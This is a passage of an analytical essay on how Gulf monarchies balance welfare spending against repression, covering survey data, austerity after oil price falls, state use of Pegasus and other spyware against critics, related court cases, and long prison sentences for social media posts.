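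Interviews with dissidents may understate material motives. People tend to give creditable reasons for what they do, and few demonstrators would tell a researcher that they wanted a bigger housing loan. More importantly, such interviews could miss people who stayed at home to protect a government salary, since they may never have thought of themselves as dissidents. Moritz shows that benefits did not stop everyone from dissenting, but not how many people they did stop. Her work on Oman also suggests that material conditions mattered. She found that the way the state spent its oil money between 1990 and 2014 had left many Omanis feeling unequally treated.

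Survey data give more detail about the people who stayed at home. In early 2009, two years before the uprising, the political scientist Justin Gengler ran the first mass political survey of Bahraini citizens, with a nationally representative sample of 435 households. *Bahrain's Sunni Awakening*, his 2012 article for the research organisation MERIP, estimates how likely people were to have joined a demonstration in the previous three years, holding other factors equal. For Sunnis, the likelihood was 7 per cent among those who described their household finances as very good and 45 per cent among those who described them as very poor. For Shia, the corresponding estimates were 48 and 51 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

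Better-off Sunnis tended to be less politically active, but prosperity made no visible difference among Shia. Gengler argues that Shia objected to a system that limited their status and power because of their religion, and that more money would not have changed this. However, his sample was small, and household finances predicted political participation in only two of his six statistical models, both times only among Sunnis.

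Bahrain's government did not offer Sunnis and Shia the same deal. In the same survey, 13 per cent of Sunni households had a member in the police or armed forces. None of the 127 employed Shia men who gave their occupation worked in either. Police jobs benefited Sunnis and also served as a means of controlling the Shia. In *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf*, Gengler argues that the government was unwilling to offer all citizens the rentier bargain, and that some would not have accepted it.

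After 2011 loyal Sunnis began to complain that the government was spending money to pacify its opponents while their own support went unrewarded. They also wanted it to treat those opponents more harshly. In January 2012, when the state overturned the death sentences of two protesters convicted of murdering policemen, a columnist in a hardline newspaper accused it of making suspicious deals with traitors. Supporters like these press a ruler to be more generous to some citizens and more repressive towards others, and he may lose support if he cuts back on either.

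### Whether citizens approve of their governments

Events in Bahrain do not show that most Gulf citizens wanted their rulers gone. In *The Political Economy of Sectarianism in the Gulf*, Gengler (2016) analysed surveys conducted in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar between 2013 and 2016. Even in Bahrain, 72 per cent of citizens said that their trust in government institutions was high or very high, and only 7 per cent said they had none. Among the other three countries, Qataris were the most likely to agree that citizens should always support the state's decisions, even when they disagree with them, and Omanis were the least likely.

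Gengler also asked people to name their country's most important goal, and found that their answers affected how much financial satisfaction mattered to their political attitudes. Among Qataris who did not mention security and stability, those least satisfied with their finances had an estimated 18 per cent chance of agreeing strongly that citizens should always defer to the state. Among equally dissatisfied Qataris who put stability first, the chance was 64 per cent, close to the 75 per cent estimated for the most satisfied people in that group. The pattern was weaker in Kuwait. In Bahrain, too, economic satisfaction raised trust only among people with other priorities. In Oman, neither financial satisfaction nor concern for stability explained people's attitudes.

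Gengler concludes that rulers can offer protection from danger in place of money. A ruler whose people fear civil war, Iran or terrorists can keep their support with fewer benefits, so he has a reason to exaggerate these threats. This differs from ruling through fear of the police, because citizens are afraid of someone else and look to the state for safety.

Survey respondents may not have meant what they said. Someone who worries about who might see his answers will say that he trusts the government, and he may also pick "security and stability" as the top national goal because rulers name the same goal. In the data, he would look like a citizen who values stability and defers to the state however poor he is, which is the pattern Gengler found in Qatar. Such caution cannot explain all the findings, because in Bahrain people who put stability first were, other things being equal, *less*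 favourable to the government.

Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government", and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing anyone's answer. Direct questions, like the ones about trust and deference, don't give respondents this protection. The Bahraini figure of 72 per cent is best read as an upper limit, though many citizens probably approve of governments that have made them far richer than their grandparents.

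### Cheaper oil and smaller benefits

Brent crude, the usual benchmark for international oil prices, averaged about $111 a barrel in 2011, $52 in 2015 and $44 in 2016. In the last days of 2015, Saudi Arabia, facing a budget deficit of about $98 billion, raised fuel prices by 40 per cent and made sweeping cuts to subsidies for electricity, water and other goods. By the summer of 2016, Gengler reports, every Gulf government except Kuwait's had moved to cut subsidies. Qatar could best afford to keep them, but its emir had already warned citizens that the state could no longer "provide for everything".

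Cutting state employees' pay proved harder. In September 2016 the Saudi government reduced ministers' salaries by a fifth and suspended many of the bonuses and allowances that state employees relied on. King Salman, Abdullah's successor, restored the allowances on 22 April 2017. Officials said the budget was doing better than expected, though oil was still selling for about half its 2011 price. Activists had also been calling on social media for protests on 21 April, and the king may have had the unrest of 2011 in mind.

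The next measure was a value-added tax of 5 per cent, which all six states had agreed to introduce. Saudi Arabia and the UAE did so on 1 January 2018, Bahrain a year later and Oman in 2021. The Saudi government started the Citizen Account payments just before the tax took effect, and within days afterwards the king granted state employees a further 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for a year. When oil prices collapsed again in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled the tax to 15 per cent and ended the monthly allowance. It kept the higher rate after oil prices recovered.

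The Saudi government could soften the first round of cuts by drawing down its foreign reserves, which it did by more than $200 billion between 2014 and 2017. This complicates any test based on oil prices, because a ruler with savings does not have to choose between paying for welfare and paying for police as soon as his income falls.

### Whether repression moved the opposite way

If benefits and coercion were substitutes, repression should have grown as benefits shrank in 2015 and 2016 and eased once they partly returned in 2017. The first half of this prediction fits well with Saudi Arabia's execution of 47 people in January 2016, a week after the subsidy cuts. Among them was Nimr al-Nimr, a Shia cleric who had led protests in 2011. Many observers thought the government wanted to distract Sunni citizens from the price rises, but police had arrested al-Nimr in 2012 and a court had sentenced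 him to death in October 2014, before the government had cut anything. Bahrain also became harsher during the years of austerity, and in July 2016 a court there dissolved al-Wefaq, the largest opposition group.

The second half of the prediction does not hold in Saudi Arabia. The king restored the allowances in April 2017, and in September the authorities arrested a group of prominent clerics and writers. In November they detained princes and businessmen. Repression had also grown in the years when money was plentiful. The UAE had almost no unrest in 2011, but in 2013, when oil was about $109 a barrel, it put 94 people on trial together for plotting against the state and convicted 69 of them.

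Gulf governments increased both spending and coercion in 2011, which rules out the idea that they repress only when they cannot afford to pay. It does not show that generosity and coercion are complements, because the threat had also grown, and a bigger budget can raise both by itself, as in the worked example.

The best evidence that repression substituted for welfare is the contrast between 2017 and 2020. In 2017 the Saudi government reversed a pay cut after seven months, but in 2020, after several years of arrests, it tripled a tax and left it in place. Fear may have made generosity less necessary, but the pandemic also gave the government an excuse it had lacked in 2017, and by 2020 citizens were used to paying the tax.

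The Saudi succession makes it harder to tell how much of this the fall in oil prices caused. Abdullah died on 23 January 2015, when oil had already lost more than half its value. Salman began his reign by giving state employees two months' extra salary, so benefits rose as income fell, for a reason unrelated to oil. He made his son Mohammed defence minister, put him in charge of economic policy and named him crown prince in June 2017. Under Abdullah, several senior princes had shared power, and each could protect his own clients. Mohammed took control of the budget and the security services within about two years. He was behind the subsidy cuts, the new taxes and the arrests, and he may have wanted all of them whatever the price of oil. In Wintrobe's terms, Saudi Arabia may have moved from a ruler who mainly wanted a quiet reign to one who wants power for its own sake.

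Oman and Qatar suffered the same fall in prices as Saudi Arabia and also cut subsidies, but neither changed its ruler between 2014 and 2019. Oman jailed journalists and closed a newspaper in 2016 over reports of corruption in the judiciary, but neither country saw anything like the Saudi arrests of 2017. This is some evidence that the change of ruler in Saudi Arabia mattered more than the loss of income.

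## Spyware and state hacking units

Gulf governments bought spyware whether oil prices were high or low. By 2011, spyware called FinFisher was on the computer of at least one critic of Bahrain's government. The UAE apparently became a customer of the Israeli company NSO Group in 2013, when oil sold for more than $100 a barrel, and Saudi Arabia and Bahrain seem to have followed in 2017, during austerity. These dates come from *The Great iPwn* (2020), a report by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that has investigated many such attacks. Oil prices probably made little difference because watching a few hundred people costs little compared with a welfare budget.

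### What spyware collects and who sells it

NSO's main product, Pegasus, turns a phone into a listening device. The English judge Pushpinder Saini (2026) described what it does in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, relying mainly on a leaked product booklet. Pegasus first copies everything stored on the phone, then sends new data as it arrives. Its operator can also track the phone's location, record calls, capture the screen, and switch on the microphone or camera to record whoever is nearby. Encrypted messaging apps offer no protection because the spyware has access to the phone itself. The operator can later remove Pegasus remotely and keep the data.

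SMEX (2025), a digital rights group for West Asia and North Africa, found that NSO, Intellexa, Cellebrite and Candiru were the most active companies in the region. Israeli firms dominate the market, though some governments in the region once favoured Italy's Hacking Team. FinFisher began as a British product and later belonged to a German company. SMEX cites research by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found that 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies, bought spyware or similar tools between 2011 and 2023.

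The Gulf is one of the spyware industry's most important markets. According to Citizen Lab, governments there reportedly pay a hefty premium for extra services, such as help analysing what the spyware collects. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* has reported that Oman is also a customer of NSO, and that Israel forbids the company to do business with Qatar. Much less evidence has emerged about Kuwait, Oman and Qatar than about the other three monarchies, but they may be spying on their critics with products that investigators know less well.

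### How investigators identify the attacker

Proving that a phone was hacked is easier than proving who hacked it. Investigators look for traces already seen on other infected phones and for contact with servers linked to the spyware's seller. If they find these, Citizen Lab usually says with "high confidence" that the phone had Pegasus on it.

Identifying the customer takes more inference. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab sorted 1,091 Pegasus servers into 36 groups, assuming that each served one government, and gave each operator a code name. He studied whom each operator watched and where. All six publicly known targets of the operator he called KINGDOM had a clear connection to Saudi Arabia, and no other operator showed signs of infecting phones inside the country. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to states, and Saudi Arabia bought it in 2017. Saini concluded that, without evidence to the contrary,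 KINGDOM was clearly the Saudi state.

Citizen Lab was more cautious about who hacked Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. In July and August 2020, Pegasus operators broke into 36 personal phones belonging to its journalists, producers, presenters and executives. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had cut off relations with Qatar three years earlier and demanded that it close the channel. One operator spied on 18 of the phones and another on 15, including one phone that both hacked. Citizen Lab attributed the first operator to Saudi Arabia and the second to the UAE, each with "medium confidence", because each mainly spied on people in the country it was attributed to and had a link to an earlier attack on one of that country's critics. Citizen Lab thought it less likely that the UAE ran both. It could not identify the two operators that hacked the remaining four phones.

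The investigation began in January 2020, when Tamer Almisshal, a presenter who suspected that someone might hack him, agreed to let Citizen Lab monitor his phone's internet traffic. His programme had covered an attempted coup in Qatar and the finances of Emirati businessmen. Six months later, the researchers saw the phone contact a Pegasus server and then send about 270 megabytes of data to unfamiliar addresses within 16 hours. Most victims have no such record, and Citizen Lab suspects that the infections it found were a tiny fraction of the total.

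Marczak's methods have held up in court. In 2021 he testified in an English family case about whether the ruler of Dubai had authorised the hacking of his children's mother and her associates. The ruler's barrister cross-examined Marczak over two days. The judge, Andrew McFarlane, found him an impressive witness who did not overstate the science, and ruled that the allegations were true.

### Bahrain

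The lawyer Mohammed Al-Tajer defended political prisoners in Bahrain and led a coalition of human rights groups. In 2011 he received a CD containing a video of himself and his wife, filmed with a hidden camera in his beach house. His computer was infected with FinFisher at about the same time. Citizen Lab's *Pearl 2 Pegasus* (2022) links this blackmail operation to the Bahraini government. Al-Tajer refused to give in, and the video appeared on pro-government websites. During that year's crackdown the authorities also arrested and tortured him.

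A Pegasus operator hacked Al-Tajer's phone at least three times in September 2021. By then he had given up human rights work to focus on his legal career, and he said he could not understand what information anyone still wanted from him. The first hack came about a week after Citizen Lab had published evidence of Pegasus on other Bahrainis' phones, so the publicity evidently did not deter whoever was responsible.

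Sharifa Siwar, a psychiatrist, accused a member of the royal family of involvement in a scheme to supply schoolchildren with prescription drugs. She spent several months in prison for her allegations before the king pardoned her in May 2021. The state seems to have kept watching her after her release, as a Pegasus operator hacked her phone about a month later, on 10 June. Prosecutors revived the case in November and she fled to Britain. Amnesty International (2022), in *Bahrain*, independently confirmed the infections of Siwar, Al-Tajer and a journalist who remains anonymous.

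For some victims, the hacking followed violence. In 2017, officers of Bahrain's National Security Agency beat and sexually assaulted the human rights defender Ebtisam al-Saegh and threatened her with rape if she continued her work, according to research described in The Intercept's *Pegasus Spyware Used Against Dozens of Activist Women in the Middle East*. Pegasus infected her phone at least eight times between August and November 2019. When she found out, she became afraid to have the phone near her at home, even with her family.

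Citizen Lab's *From Pearl to Pegasus* (2021) notes that its researchers had seen the Bahraini government use Pegasus only in Bahrain and Qatar, so another government may have hacked a Bahraini activist in London. This uncertainty matters in court, where a claimant has to prove which state was responsible.

Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini exiles in Britain, are preparing for trial in their lawsuit against Bahrain. They allege that its agents infected their computers with FinFisher spyware from about September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric injury when they learned of it in 2014. Bahrain has long called the claims false, The Record reports, and it argued that as a foreign state it was immune from the lawsuit. The UK Supreme Court rejected the immunity argument by three votes to two on 27 July 2026. In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*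 (2026), the majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain even if the hacker is abroad. Lord Leggatt, one of the dissenting judges, argued that someone who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, and that only the effects occur in Britain.

The judges assumed the facts for the sake of argument, so nobody has yet proved that Bahrain hacked the two men. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026), in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, list similar British claims against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Those claims may now move faster. The three work for Citizen Lab and another group that campaigns against spyware. They welcome the ruling but expect claimants to struggle to prove who carried out an attack. In the United States such claims usually fail, because courts there require the entire wrong to have happened on American soil.

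### Ahmed Mansoor and the Emirati hacking programme

In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati engineer and poet who had long called for a free press and democratic rights in the UAE, received text messages designed to install Pegasus on his iPhone. Marczak examined the messages and traced them to servers belonging to NSO, which gave researchers their first good look at the product. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, judged that the Emirati government was probably behind the attempt.

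Security forces raided Mansoor's home on 20 March 2017 and have held him ever since. He was then the last human rights defender still working openly in the country. In May 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined him a million dirhams ($272,000) for spreading "false news" to harm the state's reputation. Human Rights Watch (2025) says the charges were based entirely on his activism, including emails and WhatsApp messages to it and other human rights organisations. Mansoor sits on Human Rights Watch's regional advisory committee.

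Prosecutors tried him again with 83 others over an alleged terrorist organisation. In July 2024 a court sentenced him to another 15 years, and on 4 March 2025 the country's highest court rejected his appeal. Both trials were closed to the public. Human Rights Watch says the authorities have kept him in solitary confinement without books, television or radio, and for years without a mattress. The UAE denies mistreating him but does not let independent observers visit.

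No published evidence shows that spyware produced the case against Mansoor, and a government that could arrest him at home hardly needed it. His imprisonment shows that it can take little repression to silence a small community of activists. He was the last person who openly criticised the state, so after jailing him it had almost nobody left to arrest for open criticism.

Besides relying on NSO, the UAE built its own hacking unit with American help. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) recounts the unit's history, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation. In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help it set up an equivalent of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. CyberPoint brought in more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. Its US government licence for the work allowed it to collect information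 inside and outside the UAE but not to target Americans.

New recruits to the unit, known as Project Raven, received two briefings. In the first, they heard that the unit defended the country against hackers and terrorists. In the second, they learned that their real job was to break into other people's systems. The unit first targeted members of the Islamic State, and later also foreign governments, journalists and human rights activists. It also swept up Americans' communications, reportedly including emails of Michelle Obama, then the First Lady. Some staff objected and helped to write rules on handling Americans' data, but the unit did not always follow them.

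In late 2015 the Emirati company DarkMatter took over the project. Some of the Americans left, and others went to work for DarkMatter without a new licence. The company then acquired Karma, a tool that could break into iPhones without any action by their owners. Reported numbers of Karma targets range from hundreds to thousands. The targets included a Yemeni activist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize and the chairmen of Al Jazeera and another broadcaster. *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE* (Schectman and Bing, 2021) adds that Emirati security forces later tortured some of the activists the unit had spied on.

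In September 2021 three of the Americans, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, admitted to breaking US laws on hacking and on exporting military technology. They agreed to pay $1.69 million between them and gave up any future security clearance. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. Van Grack, a former senior Justice Department official, and Folio call the deal extraordinarily lenient but see practical reasons for it. Many other Americans had done similar work without facing charges, and the three could have argued that they thought it was legal. Former members of the unit said their superiors had assured them that the US government approved of the work.

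DarkMatter faces a civil lawsuit from Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, who says that its hacking enabled her imprisonment and torture in Saudi Arabia. If she is right, one Gulf monarchy spied on another's critic. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represents her, an American judge ruled in August 2025 that her claim under US computer crime law could proceed. DarkMatter Group (2025) filed its answer that October. Alhathloul has left prison, but when her lawyers last reported on her situation, she was still banned from leaving the country.

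### Saudi informants at Twitter

Spyware is of little use against anonymous critics because the state has to know whose phone to hack. To identify these critics, Saudi officials recruited Twitter employees, as many Saudis discussed politics on the platform.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutors said he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on the platform, in exchange for a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* states that the information could be used to identify and locate users. When FBI agents came to his home in Seattle, Abouammo said the money was for consulting and emailed them a fake invoice. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced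 him to 42 months in prison.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's convictions, for falsifying a document, because prosecutors should have tried him for it in Seattle. The ruling left his other convictions in place, including the one for acting as an unregistered foreign agent (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). He had left prison a year earlier.

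Another employee, Ali Alzabarah, is accused of accessing thousands of accounts for Saudi Arabia. Middle East Eye reports that he left the United States before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested the accusation. If it is true, he gave the Saudi government information about far more people than Abouammo did.

### Ghanem Al-Masarir

The fullest judicial account of a Gulf state's campaign against one critic concerns Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who has lived in England since 2003. He began mocking the royal family online in 2008, and his YouTube videos have drawn more than 345 million views, mostly from within Saudi Arabia. According to Saini, the Saudi authorities tried other ways to silence him before turning to spyware. The state broadcaster complained to YouTube, which removed two of his channels and later restored one. Hackers broke into his Facebook account and deleted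 his Instagram account. In September 2017, a prince related by marriage to Crown Prince Mohammed phoned him and said, "we will get you here in our ways".

That year Al-Masarir also received a human rights award from a supposed charity in Oslo. One of the two men who presented it later confessed that the prize was fake. He said a representative of the Saudi government had paid for the meeting as part of a plot to gain Al-Masarir's trust and "get rid of" him.

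Between 20 and 24 June 2018, Al-Masarir received three text messages disguised as messages from a newspaper, a delivery company and a news service. All three were traced to KINGDOM. Omar Abdulaziz, another Saudi satirist, received an almost identical delivery message in Canada the same day Al-Masarir received his. The operator infected both of Al-Masarir's iPhones, and Marczak's data show devices on his internet provider's network contacting KINGDOM's servers in July, August and September.

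On 31 August two men, one wearing an earpiece, followed Al-Masarir from a London café. One demanded to know who he was to talk about the Saudi royal family, and then they attacked him and called him a "slave of Qatar". As an ambulance crew treated him, a man who introduced himself as a Saudi rice importer warned Al-Masarir's friend to stay away from him and claimed "we run the police". Britain granted Al-Masarir asylum that October. A year later, officials woke him at three in the morning to tell him his life was in imminent danger.

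Al-Masarir sued Saudi Arabia in November 2019. The kingdom claimed immunity and also argued that he had not shown it was responsible. In August 2022 another judge, Julian Knowles, rejected both arguments and found that Saudi Arabia was probably behind the hacking and the assault. The kingdom appealed the immunity ruling but did not provide the security for costs that the court required, so the court dismissed the appeal. The kingdom's lawyers withdrew in December 2023 and it took no further part in the case. It also ignored orders to pay £150,000 and £180,000 towards Al-Masarir's costs.

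On 26 January 2026 Saini ordered Saudi Arabia to pay £3,025,662.83. The award included £500 for the beating and £100,000 for psychiatric injury. Nearly all the rest, about £2.9 million, was for income that Al-Masarir had lost or would lose because he could no longer make videos. He suffers from severe depression, rarely leaves home and cannot work.

Saini ruled without a trial because nobody was defending the case, so no opposing witness challenged the evidence at that stage. The 2022 finding carries more weight because Saudi Arabia contested that hearing, though its only witness was its own solicitor. The evidence for the assault is weaker than the evidence for the hacking. It consists of what strangers said, an earpiece and Saudi Arabia's obvious motive.

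Al-Masarir may not receive the money. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) questions how anyone can enforce such awards, and Saini expected that Al-Masarir would have to pursue Saudi assets outside England and Wales.

Discovering the spyware, more than the spyware itself, made him ill. A psychiatrist told the court that the discovery would probably have caused a relapse of his depression even without the assault, because he felt that the Saudi government could follow his every movement. Secret surveillance gives a state information, but it deters only people who know or suspect that it is happening. Researchers who expose spyware may therefore spread some of the fear that the state wants, although victims who never find out cannot protect themselves or sue.

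### What the governments say

In 2021 a group of news organisations and Amnesty International published the Pegasus Project, an investigation of a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. The Emirati foreign ministry called allegations that it had spied on journalists and individuals "categorically false", according to TRENDS MENA's *Saudi Arabia, UAE deny Pegasus spyware allegations*. A Saudi official told the state news agency that the claims were untrue and that the kingdom's policies "do not condone such practices". NSO maintains that its software is only for fighting terrorism and other crime, and blames any other use on "rogue" operators. Its spokesman also rejected the 2022 findings from Bahrain as unsubstantiated, according to The Media Line's *Phones of Bahraini Citizens Found Hacked With Pegasus Spyware*.

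The Saudi denial is hard to believe after the Al-Masarir case, because the kingdom had years to present evidence and chose not to. The Emirati denial concerned Pegasus, so it is not directly contradicted by the admissions of the three Americans, who used other tools. But those admissions show that the UAE had a hacking programme that reportedly targeted the same kinds of people. NSO also insists that it sells only to states, which makes it hard for any government to suggest that a private enemy of the victim was responsible.

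### Whom the states watch

The confirmed victims are few and carefully chosen, mainly lawyers, journalists, satirists and organisers. An infected phone can reveal much more than its owner's affairs, because a lawyer's phone holds clients' secrets and a reporter's phone holds the names of sources. Siwar said she feared for everyone who had been in contact with her.

Known cases give a distorted picture because investigators mostly examine the phones of people who ask for help. An activist with friends at a human rights organisation may send a phone to investigators in Toronto, but a cabinet minister who suspects his own government of spying on him will probably keep quiet. The leaked list partly corrects for this. It contains hundreds of Bahraini numbers, and Amnesty International UK counts more than two dozen members of the government among their owners, including MPs, cabinet members and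 royals. Religious figures close to the regime are also on the list.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *‘Most harmful thing’* points out that a number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. But the list seems to have some connection to real attacks, since it includes five of the nine Bahraini activists on whose phones Citizen Lab had found Pegasus by August 2021. It is also unclear which government selected the officials. Bahrain may have been checking on its own supporters, or a neighbour may have been spying on Bahrain.

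A ruler would have good reason to watch people who owe him their positions. They are better placed than any exile to overthrow him, and he cannot be sure of their loyalty, a problem Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma. The English court judgment on Dubai's ruler shows that someone with access to Pegasus may even use it against his own family.

Even a thousand Bahraini numbers would be fewer than one for every 500 citizens. This selectivity is equally consistent with generosity and coercion being complements and with the two merely coexisting.

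Exiles are a clearer case because they depend little on state benefits. Al-Masarir had no government salary or state-funded house to lose, and the Saudi state could not easily take away the audience that provided his income, but surveillance and threats still gave it power over him. Freedom House has found that at least 19 of the 48 governments it identifies as repressing people abroad have used spyware to do so. Spying can also prepare the way for violence. Citizen Lab found evidence that Saudi Arabia had hacked people close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before its agents killed him in 2018.

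### What it costs

No reliable figure has emerged for what any Gulf government paid for Pegasus. The best available guide is a leaked 2022 Intellexa order sheet, cited by SMEX, that listed ten infections at a time for €8 million with a 12-month warranty. That is about 1 per cent of what Saudi Arabia's Citizen Account pays households in a month. Bribing an insider can cost less. The watch and payments that Reuters lists for Abouammo total $242,000.

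Spyware is very expensive per person, though. If the €8 million bought one year of use, each of the ten places cost €800,000, while the Citizen Account costs about $960 a year for each person it covers. At that rate, watching one in every thousand Saudi citizens at the same time would cost €16 billion a year, more than the Citizen Account's annual budget of roughly $10 billion. A large customer would surely negotiate a discount, and an operator can move to a new target after finishing with one. Even so, at anything like these prices, a ruler could not cut everyone's benefits and rely on spyware to keep them quiet.

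The software is also a small part of the cost of coercion, because a state must pay people to read the intercepted messages, make arrests and guard prisoners. King Abdullah created 60,000 Interior Ministry jobs in 2011. At that year's Saudi minimum wage, their salaries would come to at least $576 million a year, more than 60 times the price on Intellexa's order sheet.

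## Prison for online speech

Many critics publish their views, so the police do not need to hack them to learn what they think. All six Gulf monarchies treat some social media posts as crimes, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have tried peaceful critics in courts that also handle terrorism.

### How a post becomes a terrorism case

The Anti-Cybercrime Law of 2007 is one of the two laws Saudi prosecutors mainly rely on. It deals mostly with hacking and fraud, but its Article 6 covers online material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000). SMEX's *Criminalizing Truth* (2026) notes that the authorities have stretched this article to cover videos of air strikes.

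The 2017 counterterrorism law carries heavier penalties. Its definition of terrorism includes disturbing public order and does not require violence. It also sets a prison term of five to ten years for describing the king or crown prince in a way that offends religion or justice. Prosecutors can charge someone under both laws for the same few posts, and judges can add the penalties together.

Cases under the counterterrorism law go to the Specialised Criminal Court in Riyadh. The government set it up in 2008 to try suspected members of al-Qaeda, but within a few years it was also trying human rights activists. Prosecutors may hold a suspect for up to 90 days without contact with the outside world, and the court can extend pretrial detention beyond a year.

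The authorities do not always follow even these rules. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan worked for the head of the Saudi Red Crescent in Riyadh and posted satire anonymously on Twitter. His family suspects that Saudi Arabia's informants at the company helped identify him. According to *Abdulrahman al-Sadhan*, a case file kept by ALQST, a group that documents abuses in the kingdom, plainclothes officers arrested him at his office on 12 March 2018 without showing a warrant. His family heard nothing for 23 months, until he phoned them from prison in February 2020. He phoned again a year later, when officials told him that he faced no charges and would soon be released, but nine days after that call he was on trial.

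The charges against al-Sadhan included "preparing, storing and sending material prejudicial to public order and religious values", which follows Article 6 almost word for word. According to ALQST, the prosecution relied on confessions that interrogators obtained by torture, and the court held several hearings in secret. ALQST also received information that he had suffered electric shocks and beatings that broke his bones. On 5 April 2021 the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, followed by a 20-year ban on leaving the country, which would last until about 2058 if he serves the full sentence. An appeal court upheld the sentence that October, and he is still in prison.

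Travel bans are common. In 2025 the Saudi authorities released a number of people they had jailed for what they said, but Amnesty International's *Human rights in Saudi Arabia* records that some then could not leave the country. A ban costs the state almost nothing, since border officers already check passports, and it keeps former prisoners where the police can arrest them again.

The other monarchies have similar laws. In the UAE it is a crime to publish or share anything that contradicts official statements or might "incite public opinion". In Qatar, resharing a "rumour" can bring five years in prison, or ten in wartime. Kuwait's minimum sentence for spreading rumours that undermine national security is three years. Kuwait adopted a terrorism law in March 2026. According to Amnesty International's *Gulf states* (2026), the law's definition of terrorism includes trying to force a public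 body to do something or to hold back from doing it. Read literally, this could cover a strike or a campaign to keep a hospital open.

### Sentences that rise and fall

Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds, had about 2,600 followers on Twitter. She shared posts by women's rights activists and called for the release of prisoners, including Loujain Alhathloul, who is now suing DarkMatter. A stranger told her online that he had reported her through a police app, though nobody has shown that this led to the case against her. Police arrested her in January 2021 while she was on holiday in Saudi Arabia.

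In March 2022 the Specialised Criminal Court sentenced al-Shehab to six years in prison on charges that included helping people who sought to disturb public order. Prosecutors sought a longer sentence, and in August the appeal judges raised it to 34 years, followed by a 34-year travel ban. After a further review, judges reduced the prison sentence to 27 years in January 2023, and in September 2024 to four years in prison and four suspended. She left prison in February 2025 but could not leave the country.

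Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, had even fewer readers. His anonymous accounts had ten followers, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi court overturns death sentence against retired teacher over posts on X*. He complained about unemployment, criticised the king, the crown prince and the kingdom's foreign policy, and called for the release of imprisoned clerics. Police arrested him in the summer of 2022, and on 9 July 2023 the Specialised Criminal Court sentenced him to death on terrorism charges.

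In August 2024, SANAD, a British-based group that campaigned for the retired teacher al-Ghamdi, announced in *The Saudi Court of Appeal overturns the death sentence against retired teacher* that judges had cancelled his death sentence without yet setting a new one. The judges sentenced him to 30 years in prison on 24 September, according to Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia*. The Saudi government spends heavily on jobs and cash payments partly to prevent discontent over living standards, but it also imprisoned al-Ghamdi, whose complaints included unemployment.

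Ahmed al-Doush is a British citizen who worked as a senior business analyst for Bank of America. Saudi police arrested him at Riyadh airport on 31 August 2024 as he was going home after a visit with his wife and children. His family has linked the case to a 2018 post about Sudan that he had deleted. Amnesty International's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in May 2025. Judges cut the sentence to eight years in June 2025 and to five in April 2026. He was still in prison at that point, and his mental health had deteriorated badly. A UN panel of experts on arbitrary detention has called for his immediate release.

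| | First sentence | Heaviest sentence | Latest known sentence | Latest known situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman al-Sadhan | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | In prison |
| Salma al-Shehab | 6 years | 34 years | 4 years, plus 4 suspended | Released in February 2025 |
| Mohammed al-Ghamdi | Death | Death | 30 years | In prison |
| Ahmed al-Doush | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | In prison in April 2026 |

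Al-Shehab's prison term went from six years to 34, then 27, then four, all for the same posts. The wording of the law cannot explain these changes, and she could not have predicted them. A defendant who has seen what happened to her may decide it is safer not to appeal.

### Why obscure people get long sentences

Someone with ten followers is no threat to a government, so the usual explanation is that such sentences are meant to frighten everyone else. If the state punished only famous critics, other people could conclude that they were too unimportant to arrest. In a report carried by the Sri Lankan news outlet Ada Derana, the Saudi activist Lina Alhathloul interpreted al-Ghamdi's death sentence as a message that "nobody is safe and even a tweet can get you killed".

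Long sentences also make up for a low chance of getting caught. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who criticise the king online goes to prison. A one-month sentence then averages out to about four minutes in prison per critic, which would deter hardly anyone. A 20-year sentence averages out to about 18 hours, and most people would probably fear a tiny chance of losing 20 years more than this average suggests. A few harsh sentences are also much cheaper than watching or imprisoning thousands of people.

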